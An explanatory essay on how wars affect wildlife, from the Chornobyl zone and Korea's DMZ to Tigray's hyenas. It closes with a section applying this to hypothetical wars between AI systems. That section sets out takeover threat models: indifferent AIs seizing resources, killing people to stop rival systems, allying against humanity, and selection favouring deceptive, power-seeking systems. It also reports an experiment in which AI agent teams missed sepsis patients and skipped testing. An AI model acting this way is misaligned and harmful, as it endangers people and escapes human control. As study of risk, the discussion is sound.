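| Brown hare | More active at night on days with fires |
| Lynx | More detections near places with people |
| Wild boar and raccoon dog | Avoided places with people |

The cameras detected the fewest roe deer on the day after the Russians left. In Science Norway's *When the Russians invaded Chornobyl, the wildlife cameras were still running*, Kudrenko said this was probably because Ukrainian forces were moving through to secure the area. If so, the deer reacted to Ukrainian troops as they did to Russian ones.

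Mines from the war also killed at least three Przewalski's horses in the zone, according to the Doñana Biological Station's *The war in Ukraine alters the behavior of wildlife in Chernobyl* (2026). Conservationists brought this endangered species there in the 1990s. The scientists involved think five weeks is too short to establish long-term trends. The pictures from 2021 also stop on 21 March, so the last days of the occupation can't be compared with the same days a year earlier.

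### Why fewer photographs need not mean fewer animals

A camera photographs an animal only if the animal walks past it. The number of detections therefore depends on how much animals move as well as on how many there are. In a simple model,

detections per day ∝ D × v × w

where D is the number of animals per square kilometre, v is the distance each one travels in a day and w is the width of the strip that the camera covers. Ten deer per square kilometre that each walk 4 kilometres a day produce as many pictures as 20 that each walk 2 kilometres. If a population stays the same size but every deer moves half as much, the number of pictures halves.

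Total camera detections of red deer at Chernobyl rose as the conflict intensified, although detections at night fell. The fall at night could be mistaken for a sign that deer were dying, and the overall rise for a sign that they were breeding. Births cannot explain the rise, because red deer calves are born mainly in late spring, after the occupation had ended. Deer may have arrived from elsewhere, but it is more likely that shelling and convoys kept the same deer on the move.

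The drop in roe deer pictures is harder to interpret. The deer could have hidden, left the area or died, and all three could have contributed. The number of pictures varied from day to day with military activity, which suggests that behaviour explains much of the drop, since deaths would not explain why deer appeared more often on quiet days.

Occupancy models can partly correct for animals that researchers miss. *The Chornobyl Exclusion Zone as a wildlife refuge* (Kudrenko, 2026) used them in a survey from before the occupation. The models use repeated checks of the same place to estimate how often a species is present but undetected. If each check has a 30 percent chance of detecting lynx where they live, five checks will all miss them about 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵). This gives a better estimate of where a species lives, but not of how many animals there are.

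The pictures show that war can change how animals spend their days even when it doesn't kill them. A fox that stops hunting at night may catch less food. It is unknown whether five weeks of this did lasting harm. Kudrenko and her colleagues told Science Norway that they know of no data on how the war is affecting wild animals in the rest of Ukraine.

### Dogs at the front line

Unlike deer, which mostly need people to leave them alone, dogs depend on people for food and can lose it when people flee or die. Martsiv and colleagues studied dogs in Ukraine partly because anyone with a scale, a tape measure and a phone can collect the data. Shelter workers, vets and volunteers measured most of the dogs, and soldiers measured those at the front, so nobody had to travel into danger for the study.

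Between March 2023 and January 2024, the researchers collected data on 763 dogs of no particular breed in nine regions. Only 22 percent were strays, and the rest had owners or lived in shelters. They divided the country into the front line, other dangerous areas with frequent shelling, and safer areas in the west. The front-line sample was the smallest, with about 75 dogs, some of them known only from photographs.

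They predicted that short legs, floppy ears and unusually long or short snouts would handicap dogs fending for themselves, and would therefore be rarer near the fighting. Several body traits did differ at the front in ways consistent with some kinds of dog dying more often than others. Old and ill dogs also seem to have died in large numbers. A population can look younger and fitter after its weakest members have died, so the survivors' health is misleading.

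Surviving front-line dogs were thin for their height on average. The researchers analysed 97 hair samples from several regions for forms of carbon and nitrogen that reflect an animal's diet. The results suggested that front-line dogs were malnourished and ate food from low in the food chain, which usually means little meat.

However, nobody had measured the same populations before the war. Families who fled may have been more likely to take small, short-legged pets than large yard dogs, which would leave a similar mix behind even if no dogs had died. More than a quarter of the dogs in the study had moved from other regions because of the war, including 66 from Kherson, most of which lost their homes after the Kakhovka dam collapsed. Selective deaths are a plausible explanation for the front-line dogs' bodies, but selective evacuation could account for part of the difference, though not for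 the hunger of the dogs that stayed.

### Hyenas in Tigray

Spotted hyenas in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, also lived largely on what people threw away. Wild prey was scarce, and residents valued the hyenas for clearing bones and carcasses from towns. During the war of November 2020 to November 2022, a siege starved the region and waste collection stopped. Many of the dead lay unburied, in some places because soldiers forbade people to bury them.

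*War‐Induced Behavioral Change in Spotted Hyena (Crocuta crocuta) Populations in Tigray*, by the ecologist Gidey Yirga and colleagues, compares six battle sites with six similar places nearby where no fighting had occurred. The team did the fieldwork between November 2023 and March 2024. They analysed hair in 1,203 hyena droppings and found human hair in 6 percent of those from battle sites and in none from the other sites. Respondents reported that hyenas had fed on the bodies of civilians, but none reported attacks on living people.

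The researchers estimated hyena numbers by playing recorded hyena calls at night and counting the animals that came. The calls drew 220 hyenas at the battle sites and 98 at the other sites, and the battle site had more in all six pairs. If fighting made no difference, each pair would be like a coin toss, and the battle site would have a 1 in 64 chance of having more hyenas in all six.

This is fairly good evidence that more hyenas came to the loudspeakers where there had been fighting. It doesn't show that the war increased the hyena population, because there were no counts from before the war. Hyenas may have moved in from elsewhere, and hungry ones may answer a call more readily, which is the same problem as with the cameras at Chernobyl.

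The researchers also asked 1,200 households how many animals they had lost to hyenas, wolves and leopards since November 2018:

| | Before the war | During the war | After the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle sites | 46 | 599 | 118 |
| Sites without fighting | 105 | 330 | 207 |

Losses rose thirteenfold at the battle sites and tripled at sites with no fighting and no human hair in the droppings. Hunger can explain the tripling more easily than a taste for human remains can, since the siege cut off the waste that hyenas ate everywhere. The extra losses at the battle sites may have come from predators drawn in by the bodies or from other disruption there.

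The totals understate the rise in losses after the war because that period was shorter. The battle sites had about 1.9 losses a month in the two years before the war. The period after it lasted at most 16 months, so there were at least 7.4 a month, nearly four times as many. Households may have forgotten some of the earlier losses, which would exaggerate the rise, but they are unlikely to have forgotten most of them because a goat is valuable to a poor family.

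Hyenas in Tigray seem to have fared better in the war than the dogs at Ukraine's front line, perhaps because they could kill livestock when the waste ran out. But they may now be less secure, because people who tolerated them for cleaning the streets may not tolerate them killing goats. Herders in Balochistan did not tolerate the snow leopards that started preying on livestock.

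## Places and species that war spared

War can also protect animals by making a place too dangerous for people to hunt, farm or build there. The best-known case is the Korean Demilitarized Zone, a strip between North and South Korea where almost nobody has lived since 1953. Musk deer and black bears live in or near it, and rare cranes stop there on migration.

### A front line frozen since 1953

The Korean War stopped with an armistice, and no peace treaty followed. The armistice created a buffer extending 2 kilometres on each side of the Military Demarcation Line, which is 248 kilometres long according to Bahk (2026), in *North Korea's border fortification raises questions over DMZ buffer role*. Won, in *Wildlife and Habitat Conservation of the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ)*, gives the zone's area as 907 square kilometres, split almost equally between the two countries. A strip 4 kilometres wide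 along the whole line would cover 992 square kilometres, so the zone must be narrower in places. About three-quarters of it is forest and a fifth is grassland.

The army restricts entry to the Civilian Control Zone, south of the DMZ, but lets some people grow rice there. Many places that the public thinks of as the DMZ, such as the Cheorwon plain with its wintering birds, are in this zone. *Ecological Characteristics*, a page on the South Korean government's DMZ website, attributes much of the DMZ's reputation as unspoilt nature to this confusion.

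People lived and farmed in what is now the Korean DMZ before the war. The front line stayed in the area for about two-thirds of the fighting, and armies burnt the forests as they fought over hilltops. Much of the zone's wetland began when marsh plants took over the abandoned rice fields after the war.

During the Korean War, the land that is now the Demilitarized Zone was one of the worst places in Korea for an animal to live. It became a refuge only when the armies stopped fighting and stayed where they were, so its wildlife is poor evidence about what happens to animals on a battlefield.

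### Which animals use it

The zone's threatened animals include the white-naped crane, the red-crowned crane, the Siberian musk deer, the Asiatic black bear, the cinereous vulture and the long-tailed goral, a kind of wild goat, according to Michigan Public (2019). The cranes use the wetlands in the west, and the musk deer and bears live in the eastern mountains, according to The Guardian's *‘Landmines have become the greatest protectors’* (2025).

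These animals depend on the border in different ways. Cranes that winter at Cheorwon feed on grain left in the rice fields of the control zone, so they benefit from farmland with few people on it but might have less to eat if everyone left. The bears declined elsewhere because of poaching and shrinking habitat, so they probably gain more from the absence of people.

Published totals for the area's species vary widely. The National Institute of Ecology, a South Korean research body, counts 6,168 species, including 102 of the country's 267 endangered ones. *Natural Environment of the DMZ*, from the provincial government of Gyeonggi, gives 2,930 species and 82 endangered ones, but it counts only higher plants and vertebrates. Won lists 52 mammal species, while a 2012 government survey north of the Civilian Control Line found 19. Such totals depend on the groups of species counted, the area covered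 and the thoroughness of the search.

### How unusual is this richness?

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) report in *Proposal of a Non-Invasive Research Approach Based on a Comparative Analysis* that the DMZ and the control zone together make up 1.13 percent of South Korea's land but have about 4,315 species, or 16.5 percent of those known in the country.

That sounds like an extraordinary concentration, but almost any small area has a larger share of a country's species than of its land, because common species live nearly everywhere. Ecologists often describe the relationship as

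S = cA^z

where S is the number of species, A is the area, and c and z are constants. The exponent z is often around 0.25. At that value, an ordinary 1.13 percent of a country would have 0.0113^0.25, or about 33 percent, of its species. This is twice the share that surveyors have found along the border.

The calculation means that 16.5 percent is not evidence of unusual richness. It doesn't show that the border is poor in wildlife, because the rule is rough and surveyors have surely missed many species there. The endangered species are better evidence of richness, because many of them survive in only a few places and 38 percent of them live in or near the DMZ.

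Scientists have had great difficulty studying the DMZ up close. Kim and Cho (2005) report that researchers had surveyed it intermittently over the iron fence, but that nobody had yet combined the results into an account of its habitats and species. Bak, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Vascular flora near the iron fences in South Korea’s demilitarized zone*, recorded 1,051 kinds of plant along the fences, which run only along the zone's edge. When the Guardian's reporter set out with Kim Seung-ho, who directs the DMZ Ecology Research Institute, the defence ministry cancelled their clearance while they were on the road.

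In 2024, the army allowed Kim and colleagues' institute only one survey visit to a trail in the control zone. The researchers collected spider webs there, because webs trap hair and other traces of animal DNA. Six webs yielded DNA from 13 species of mammals, birds and amphibians, including the goral. Field surveyors had reported the endangered leopard cat based on droppings and footprints, but webs near the droppings contained DNA from domestic cats. Kim and colleagues concluded that the surveyors had probably misidentified the droppings.

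One misidentified cat hardly matters, but much of what scientists know about the border's mammals comes from tracks, droppings and occasional photographs. These can show that a species is present, but not whether there are ten animals or a thousand. There is also no survey from before the war to compare with, so although bears may be more numerous than in 1953, they could still be scarcer than in 1940.

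The most thorough recent survey, *Floristic Survey of Vascular Plants in 26 Forest Wetlands* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), found 924 kinds of plants in the DMZ and control zone, including 30 rare ones, some of them growing in mined areas. Wetlands next to farmland had a higher proportion of introduced species. This fits the idea that keeping people out protects native plants, though the wetlands may have differed in other ways.

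An earlier study, *Ecological Characteristics*, gives a less favorable account. Forestry researchers who worked around the DMZ between 1995 and 2000 judged its forest ecosystem generally poor, with high diversity in particular places. So the area is probably valuable more for still having species that most of South Korea has lost than for the condition of its forests.

### Why animals can live between two armies

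Each army deters the other from advancing, and their soldiers, fences and mines keep out civilians who might farm the empty land. The fences have also blocked some animals from moving along the mountain ranges and spreading the seeds carried in their fur. But cranes can fly over the fences, and deer that already live inside don't need to cross them.

Bahk reports that South Korea's military estimated in 2020 that there were 380,000 mines in the DMZ, out of 828,000 in the whole country. If all of them are in the southern half, there is on average about one for every 1,200 square metres, although armies lay mines in belts rather than evenly. Kim Seung-ho told The Guardian that "the landmines are doing more for conservation than anyone".

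Mines can protect wildlife because people know about them. A farmer who hears that a field contains a few mines will stay out of the whole field, but a deer will graze there and usually survive. The National Institute of Ecology's *Animals Living in the DMZ* includes a photograph of a goral in an area where people had found mines.

A danger that keeps people out, such as a minefield, helps an animal population if it kills fewer animals than those people would have killed. Suppose a herd of 1,000 deer would grow by 10 percent a year if left alone, hunters and farmers would kill 150 deer a year, and mines would kill 20. Without mines, the herd would shrink by 50 in the first year, but it would grow by 80 if mines kept people out.

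Nobody seems to have counted how many animals the mines in the DMZ kill. These deaths are easy to overlook when a population is recovering, which makes the zone look safer for animals than it is.

Fires, some natural and some caused by military activity, also help some species and harm others. They destroy trees, but grasses and other soft plants then grow quickly and feed grazing animals. *Ecological Characteristics* suggests that American military supplies brought in two kinds of ragweed during the war, and these now threaten native plants.

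The refuge has also lasted because both armies have governments that feed and pay them, so the soldiers don't need to live off deer or sell bear parts to buy weapons. Armed groups in eastern Congo had much stronger reasons to hunt. A 73-year standoff between two well-supplied armies is unusual, and animals elsewhere are unlikely to get similar protection.

### The border in 2026

The refuge depends on military decisions, and both governments are now making some that could shrink it. North Korea began clearing land, laying mines and building fences and roads close to the demarcation line in 2024. Bahk reports that it had finished about 90 percent of the clearing by August 2026, and South Korea's military expects the whole project to be complete around 2028. Clearing a strip of forest destroys habitat immediately, and new fences could divide what is left, though more mines might keep more people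 out.

The danger to people has increased too. In September 2026, two mines injured three South Korean soldiers in the DMZ. Investigators concluded that North Korea had planted the mines, according to *DMZ blast exposes heightened dangers along North Korea-South Korea border* (Teo, 2026).

The South Korean government is opening land near the DMZ to civilians. *Narrower Civilian Control Line to help develop surrounding areas* (Kang, 2026) reports that the Civilian Control Line will move from an average of 8 kilometres south of the demarcation line to an average of 6, in stages from 2027. The DMZ takes up the first 2 kilometres, so the restricted strip beyond it will narrow by about a third. The government expects to ease limits on access and land use across about 270 square kilometres.

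This might affect the cranes more than a change inside the DMZ would, because they feed in the control zone. The Lowy Institute's *DMZ changes put birds on a trip wire* warns that the ecological damage will extend far beyond the peninsula. The government's reason for the change is that better surveillance technology means the army needs less empty land (Lim 2026, *Inter-Korean Border*), but the cranes still need that land for feeding.

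Peace could leave some of these animals worse off. Kim Seung-ho fears that an agreement between the two countries would bring development. A researcher in the Harvard International Review's *Serenity in Chaos* says that even removing the mines could harm the zone's biodiversity by uprooting plants. Peace is distant for now. Bosack (2026), in *Why Seoul still hasn’t succeeded in turning the DMZ*, reports that South Korean officials are frustrated at their lack of progress in making the DMZ a "peace zone".

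### Refuges in wars that people were still fighting

Animals have sometimes gained from active wars too, but the evidence is thinner. Daskin and Pringle write that elephants multiplied prodigiously in Zimbabwe during the Bush War of the 1970s, allegedly because the bush had become too dangerous even for ivory poachers. The explanation makes sense, since soldiers on either side might shoot a poacher as an enemy. But this is one account of one war, with no comparison to a similar population at peace.

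The war helped elephants in a way that harmed other animals. Gaynor and colleagues note that elephants eventually became so numerous that they destroyed woodland other species relied on. Counting only elephants would make the war look good for wildlife in general.

Daskin and Pringle report that both rebel bases and combat were associated with slower deforestation in Sierra Leone between 1990 and 2000. Loggers and farmers had good reason to avoid such places. But rebels tend to put bases in remote forest, where few people would have cut trees anyway, so the comparison could overstate how much war protects forests.

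Guerrillas in Colombia wanted to keep forests standing because the trees hid their camps, coca fields and weapons routes. Daskin and Pringle report that militias required people to leave up to 30 percent of forests uncleared. The fighting also drove millions of people from their homes, mostly into towns, and in some smaller municipalities forest grew back on abandoned farms.

Colombia as a whole still lost forest during the conflict. People cleared many areas that had minerals or suited cattle or coca. Daskin and Pringle conclude that the war's effect on forest varied from place to place but was negative overall.

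A peace agreement in 2016 then removed the guerrillas from many of the forests they had controlled. Daskin and Pringle report that fires increased by 600 percent between 2017 and 2018 in protected areas that rebels had held. The agreement itself contributed to the wider damage to forests by granting land for farming, business and the return of displaced people.

The figure doesn't show how much forest burnt. It also compares only two years, and dry weather can greatly increase the number of fires. But deforestation in Colombia's protected areas also increased after the conflict, so weather is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The guerrillas had probably been protecting some forests, and nobody else was ready to protect them when the guerrillas left.

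Smaller cases elsewhere suggest the same mechanism. Malaysia created Royal Belum State Park in forest that had been closed to civilians and industry during hostilities near the Thai border. In Nicaragua in the 1980s, violence drove out foreign timber companies and relocations emptied some war zones of people, which allowed wildlife to recover there. Hunting fell for a different reason in Nepal, where government forces and Maoist rebels both confiscated guns from villagers. Observers think animals in public forests increased as a result, even though poachers killed more rhinos and tigers during the same war.

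Sources differ on how war affected El Salvador's forests. Daskin and Pringle cite a report that an economic downturn during the country's civil war slowed farming and forest clearing. Gaynor and colleagues mention its forests as a place where concentrated military activity degraded habitat. Both could be right if they describe different forests, or the same forest at different times.

### Damage that moves elsewhere

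People who can't use one forest may use another. Gaynor and colleagues report that guerrillas in Colombia protected large areas of forest while farmers concentrated their clearing outside those areas, and total forest cover fell dramatically.

Refuges are easy to overrate because war can move damage elsewhere without reducing it. Suppose farmers in each of two valleys clear a total of 50 hectares of forest a year. If guerrillas close one valley and its farmers move to the other, clearing falls to zero in the closed valley and rises to 100 hectares a year in the open one. A researcher comparing the two during the war might credit the guerrillas with saving 100 hectares a year, even though the total cleared across both valleys hasn't changed.

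Not all of the damage moves in this way. Some displaced Colombians went to cities and stopped farming, and a timber company that leaves Nicaragua may not find an equally good forest nearby. But researchers who study only the refuge can't tell how much harm the war prevented and how much it moved elsewhere. The same is true of Korea, where the border looks so rich in wildlife partly because South Koreans built cities, roads and farms over much of the rest of their country.

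Soldiers can also harm wildlife in a neighboring country. *Protected zones in context* (Hsiao, Garside and colleagues, 2023) mentions accusations that Zimbabwean soldiers, sent to contain Mozambique's civil war, depleted Gorongosa's elephants for ivory. If the accusations are true, Zimbabwe's army harmed Mozambique's elephants not long after Zimbabwe's own elephants had done well in a war.

### Rangers, promises and threats

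Some people have deliberately protected animals in wartime. The elephants at the Okapi reserve fared best where rangers kept patrolling, but the work was dangerous. Daskin and Pringle report that more than 150 rangers have died on the job in eastern Congo since 1980.

Rangers can often stay only if the combatants agree. Hsiao and colleagues report that park authorities in Congo have sometimes negotiated with rebels, presenting themselves as separate from the rest of the state. This is difficult when rangers carry weapons and work for one of the governments at war. In South Sudan, rangers have allegedly left their posts to rejoin armed groups on different sides, some of them under threat.

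Armed groups have also used rare animals to bargain, as when fighters in Congo threatened Virunga's gorillas or promised to spare northern white rhinos. Combatants in Colombia also declared that they would protect sensitive ecosystems.

The promise to spare the rhinos did not save them. Such a promise is easy to make and has value only while someone important is paying attention. It also may not cover the people who do the killing, since a commander can't speak for rival militias or freelance poachers.

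A group can threaten to kill animals only while some are alive, so if it wants to keep its bargaining power, it has some reason not to kill them all. This protection is weak and covers only species that outsiders value. Rebels killed hundreds of hippos around Virunga in the mid-2000s, and threatening the hippos would probably have won them far less than threatening the gorillas.

### Protected zones in law

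The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that drafts and clarifies international law, has proposed more general protection. Hsiao and colleagues report that on 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted the Commission's 27 principles on the environment and armed conflict, two of which concern protected zones.

Principle 4 calls on states to designate areas of environmental importance as protected zones in case of war. Under Principle 18, nobody may attack such a zone "except insofar as" it contains a military objective. The Commission suggests World Heritage Sites and parks established by international agreement as candidates.

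The exception for military objectives is large, because armies often use parks as bases and a base is a military objective. An army could therefore end a zone's protection by moving in. Without the exception, though, an army could hide in a nature reserve and be safe from attack, which no opponent would accept for long.

A ban on attacks would also fail to prevent most of the harm. It might save a forest from shelling, but it wouldn't stop a family from cutting firewood near a refugee camp, because that isn't an attack. In the African case studies, hunters and displaced people did much of the damage. Hsiao and colleagues acknowledge that many threats to protected areas come from civilians and may be outside the scope of the laws of war.

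The principles are too recent to judge their effect on wildlife, but World Heritage status, an older form of recognition, gives some idea of what to expect. Garamba already had that status when it lost its rhinos, as did Kahuzi-Biega when its elephants nearly disappeared. World Heritage status may have helped the Okapi reserve, but mainly by bringing UNESCO support for patrols. Legal status seems to protect animals when it brings money and people who can work on the ground, but rarely by itself.

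The Korean armistice is the agreement that has kept people off the largest area for the longest time, although it was not meant to protect wildlife. Both sides have largely respected the buffer zone because breaking the agreement could restart a war, a penalty that no conservation treaty has.

### What the refuges have in common

In each of these refuges, danger or armed control kept out people who would have harmed the animals more than the war did. War can protect animals this way only if people are their main threat in peacetime, and it isn't obvious what everyday threat a war between AI systems would keep away from people.

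A war zone became a refuge only if the armed groups inside it also left its animals or trees mostly alone. Soldiers in Korea had other food, and guerrillas in Colombia needed the trees for cover. The fighting at Gorongosa was dangerous enough to frighten people away, but many of those who went there anyway were armed and hungry, and hunters killed most of the large animals.

Wildlife also needs time to recover, especially animals that breed slowly. An elephant population growing at 5 percent a year takes about 14 years to double. Wildlife in the DMZ has had 73 years, but most wars are far shorter, and people usually return after a ceasefire.

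About 24 percent of the case studies that Gaynor and colleagues reviewed mention a refuge effect, but a study could mention one and still describe heavy losses overall. Researchers might also be more eager to write about a war that saved elephants than about another war that killed them. Daskin and Pringle's counts from African parks are less subject to that bias. Animals may have found refuge in some of those parks, but in too few to offset the losses elsewhere.

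War may spare forests more often than it spares the animals in them. The evidence from Colombia and Sierra Leone comes mostly from measurements of trees, and hunters can remove a forest's large animals without cutting any of it down.

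## Would AI systems at war be indifferent to people?

The comparison with wildlife assumes that AI systems would fight one another and would care little, if at all, about people. Data on wildlife deaths in human wars can't test either assumption. Most arguments about these assumptions concern AI systems that are fighting humanity or have already defeated it, and some of those arguments lead to different conclusions when the enemy is another AI system.

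### Killing without hatred

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials. More computers would help a system whether its goal was to prove theorems or to make money. Computers and factories take up land, electricity and water that people also need, and a large enough industry could overheat the planet.

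A powerful AI system that gave people no weight would take Earth's resources whenever they were worth more than the resources needed to collect them. Space holds far more energy than Earth does, but the system would still have no reason to leave Earth alone, because it could take resources from both Earth and the asteroids.

People could also be a nuisance. If they have built one powerful AI system, they might build another, and the first might kill them to prevent that. The killing would be deliberate but would not require hatred, because the system would not have this reason to kill people who couldn't build a rival. War could give it more reason to kill people, since they might repair the enemy's data centres.

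These arguments describe what a very capable and completely indifferent system would probably do. They don't show that AI systems will be indifferent.

### Might AI systems care a little?

There is a fair case that AI systems at war would not be indifferent to people. Developers train AI systems on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by people who care about others, and then reward the systems for being helpful. Evolution did not select humans for kindness to other species, yet many people give money to protect whales they will never see. If some kindness arose without being selected for, training that rewards kind behaviour might produce some too.

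*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for Soares's book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "Not in the way that matters." An AI system that acts nicely 95 percent of the time isn't necessarily 95 percent nice, because it could have many reasons for acting that way, and most of them wouldn't lead it to give people a good future. It could also have a preference that concerns people but can be satisfied without them. Someone who loves birdsong might be happy with a recording, and a system that learned to like grateful messages from users could write the messages itself.

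This is a good reason to doubt that AI systems would care about people in the right way, but it doesn't rule out a little of the right kind of concern. Whether a little would be enough depends on how much the systems would have to give up to spare people.

### What it costs to spare people

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt considers what would happen if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the systems' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Systems that could eventually use the resources of many galaxies would lose less than a billionth of the total to this delay, so even very slight concern for people could be enough for the systems to keep them alive.

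Greenblatt guesses an 85 percent chance of at least slight concern for people, either because the systems themselves care or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would compensate them for sparing people. He puts the chance that slight concern would fail to save people at about 20 percent. Together, these estimates give a roughly 70 percent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that slight concern exists and is enough to save people.

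He estimates that about half of all people would die in a takeover and that the chance of extinction is around 25 percent. He attributes about 15 of those 25 percentage points to industrial expansion by systems indifferent to people, only about 4 to systems that actively want to kill people, and the rest to the violence of the takeover itself.

Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and speculative, and the figures depend heavily on the guess about concern. A reader who found the reasoning sensible still put the chance of even a little concern at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Using 15 percent instead of 85 lowers the 70 percent chance to 12 percent.

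An AI system that cared slightly about people might also save their lives without saving much else. Greenblatt notes that a system could boil the oceans while keeping people alive in a shelter. The last two northern white rhinos similarly survive under human protection, though their keepers treat them much more kindly than such a system would treat people.

### Why war makes small costs matter

A month's delay is trivial only if no rival uses the month to gain an advantage. A war could easily be one of Greenblatt's exceptions, a race among AI systems that can't coordinate, in which any system that spared people would give up a substantial share of its resources.

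Suppose, for illustration, that two systems start out equal and their industries double in size every d months. If one pauses for t months to spare people, its size relative to its rival's is

relative size = 2^(−t/d)

A system that pauses for one month ends up about 6 percent smaller than its rival if industry doubles every year, and half its rival's size if industry doubles every month. The pause might still reduce the resources that AI systems as a whole could eventually use by only a tiny fraction, but it could decide which system gets them.

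Greenblatt counts a system's concern for people as large if it makes up more than a thousandth of what the system cares about, and guesses that there is a 30 percent chance of concern that strong. If winning were nearly all a system cared about, and sparing people reduced its chance of winning by one percentage point, the expected loss would be about ten times that threshold. A system could therefore have large concern for people by this standard and still sacrifice them to win.

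Slight concern could still protect some people in a war when sparing them took almost no effort, such as sending a convoy around a town when both roads are equally fast. The sailors on Midway could fill in foxholes that were trapping birds without helping Japan. Concern would fail mainly where people lived on something that a belligerent badly needed, or where helping them took time that the belligerent couldn't spare.

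### Are people worth keeping?

An AI system might also keep people alive because they were useful. In *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, Kiel Brennan-Marquez gives the example of gelada monkeys in Ethiopia, which let wolves wander among their young. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys make it easier for the wolves to catch rodents. Similarly, an AI system that wanted rare orchids might build robots or hire people to look for them.

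Brennan-Marquez argues that greater ability doesn't by itself make a system more dangerous, because it makes it easier to avoid people or cooperate with them as well as to destroy them. People could use ants for jobs in tight spaces, and the main reason they don't is that nobody can explain the job to an ant. AI systems don't face that obstacle with people, because they can talk to them.

Economists have a more general argument for trade, called comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system can make ten machine parts or ten meals in an hour, and a person can make one part or five meals. The system is better at both, but it gives up one part for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only a fifth of a part. Both can gain if the person cooks, the system makes parts, and they trade.

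But the person also needs food, land and energy. A commenter under *AGI will not make labor worthless* points out that if those resources could support more AI labour instead, it would make more sense for the system to get rid of the person and use the resources for AI. Something similar happened to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after cars arrived. Many of the remaining horses are alive because people enjoy having them.

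Brennan-Marquez's use of examples from nature is also flawed. Harmless relations between species are extremely common, partly because most species want different things or never meet. People can ignore plankton because the two rarely compete for the same patch of ocean. AI systems that run on electricity and occupy land would compete with people much more than plankton do.

War could make people more valuable to AI systems, at least for a while. A system that couldn't quickly replace its human technicians would have a reason to feed and defend them. Brennan-Marquez also notes that weak groups can do a lot of damage when someone threatens to destroy them. A system fighting an equal might not want a second enemy, so people who could still sabotage a power station might be able to bargain with it.

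Usefulness is not very reliable protection, though. Armies in the First World War valued and fed their horses, but millions of them died. If one AI system needed certain people, its rival would have a reason to attack them, so they would no longer be bystanders. People with no useful skills and no means of sabotage would get little of this protection.

### Would the systems fight at all?

Some invented numbers show how the bargaining model that Goldstein uses would apply to two AI systems. Suppose they dispute resources worth 100, each has an even chance of winning, and each would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each, so both would prefer an even split. But if each believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, war seems worth 60 to each, and no division of 100 can give both that much.

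The harm to people doesn't appear in this calculation if neither system cares about it. If both cared, that concern might raise each system's loss from war from 10 to 25. Even if they were just as overconfident, war would then seem worth only 45 to each, and they would again prefer to split the resources evenly. Some concern for people could therefore prevent a war, even if it were too weak to protect them once the war began.

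The other causes of war between AI and humanity that Goldstein describes may also apply between AI systems. One is a shift in power. A system that expects its rival to be much stronger next month has a reason to attack now, because the rival could break any agreement once it is stronger. This could be a serious problem if AI systems improve quickly and at different rates.

Goldstein also argues that enemies find it easier to limit a war when they have similar things to protect. Two countries, for example, can agree to spare each other's cities. AI systems may have no cities or civilians of their own, so they might have trouble agreeing with humanity to spare civilians. Two AI systems would resemble each other, but they might naturally agree to spare only each other's data centres, and would need a further reason to spare people.

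A settlement between AI systems wouldn't necessarily be good for people either. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AI systems with different goals might join forces against humanity, so people couldn't rely on playing them off against each other. European governments fought one another for centuries, yet divided most of Africa among themselves with very little fighting between them. If AI systems did the same, people could lose a great deal without any war between the systems, and the evidence from war zones wouldn't apply.

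### Would competition make AI systems selfish?

Even if developers can build AI systems that care about people, those systems might lose out to others that don't. Hendrycks (2023) makes an evolutionary argument for this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. AI systems vary, and companies copy the ones that do best. A system that follows the rule "don't break the law" has fewer options than one that follows "don't get caught breaking the law", so the second will sometimes do better. Hendrycks argues that over many generations, competition between companies and between armed forces would favour systems that deceive people, seek power and have little regard for human interests.

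A small advantage is enough if selection continues for a long time. Suppose a ruthless design starts with 1 percent of the market, and the ratio of its share to its rivals' share grows by 5 percent each generation. After 100 generations, it would have 57 percent of the market. Human generations last decades, but developers can replace AI systems every few months. Hendrycks expects the pace to become much faster if AI systems design their own successors.

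The same arithmetic can favour concern for people, because the 5 percent advantage could become a disadvantage if customers avoid ruthless systems or courts fine the companies that use them. Farmers have similarly bred dogs for centuries to guard sheep without eating them. Hendrycks accepts that people can alter the outcome, and proposes designing AI systems' motives carefully, limiting what the systems can do and creating institutions that reward cooperation.

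War would probably weaken those restraints. A losing army may use a system it would have rejected in peacetime, and a court can't easily fine a warring party. But a short war might end before selection had much effect, and the systems' attitudes would then depend mostly on their training before the war.

### Experiments on AI agents that work together

Researchers have recently tested how AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email and code, behave in groups. These experiments can show whether agents that protect people when working alone still do so in a group, though they are not about war.

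In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents running on the same AI model. The researchers tested each program on 100 patient records, 28 of them from patients with sepsis.

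The agents had two goals that nobody could achieve together. They were supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases, which means 27 of the 28, and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so even a perfect program that treated only those 27 patients would cost

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money. Mythos Preview was the most capable of the five Claude models tested, and its teams had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single Mythos Preview agent, missing about 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

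Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, so they discovered less often that it was missing patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across all the models, single agents outscored teams by 24 points on average, but the difference shrank to about 4 after the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes.

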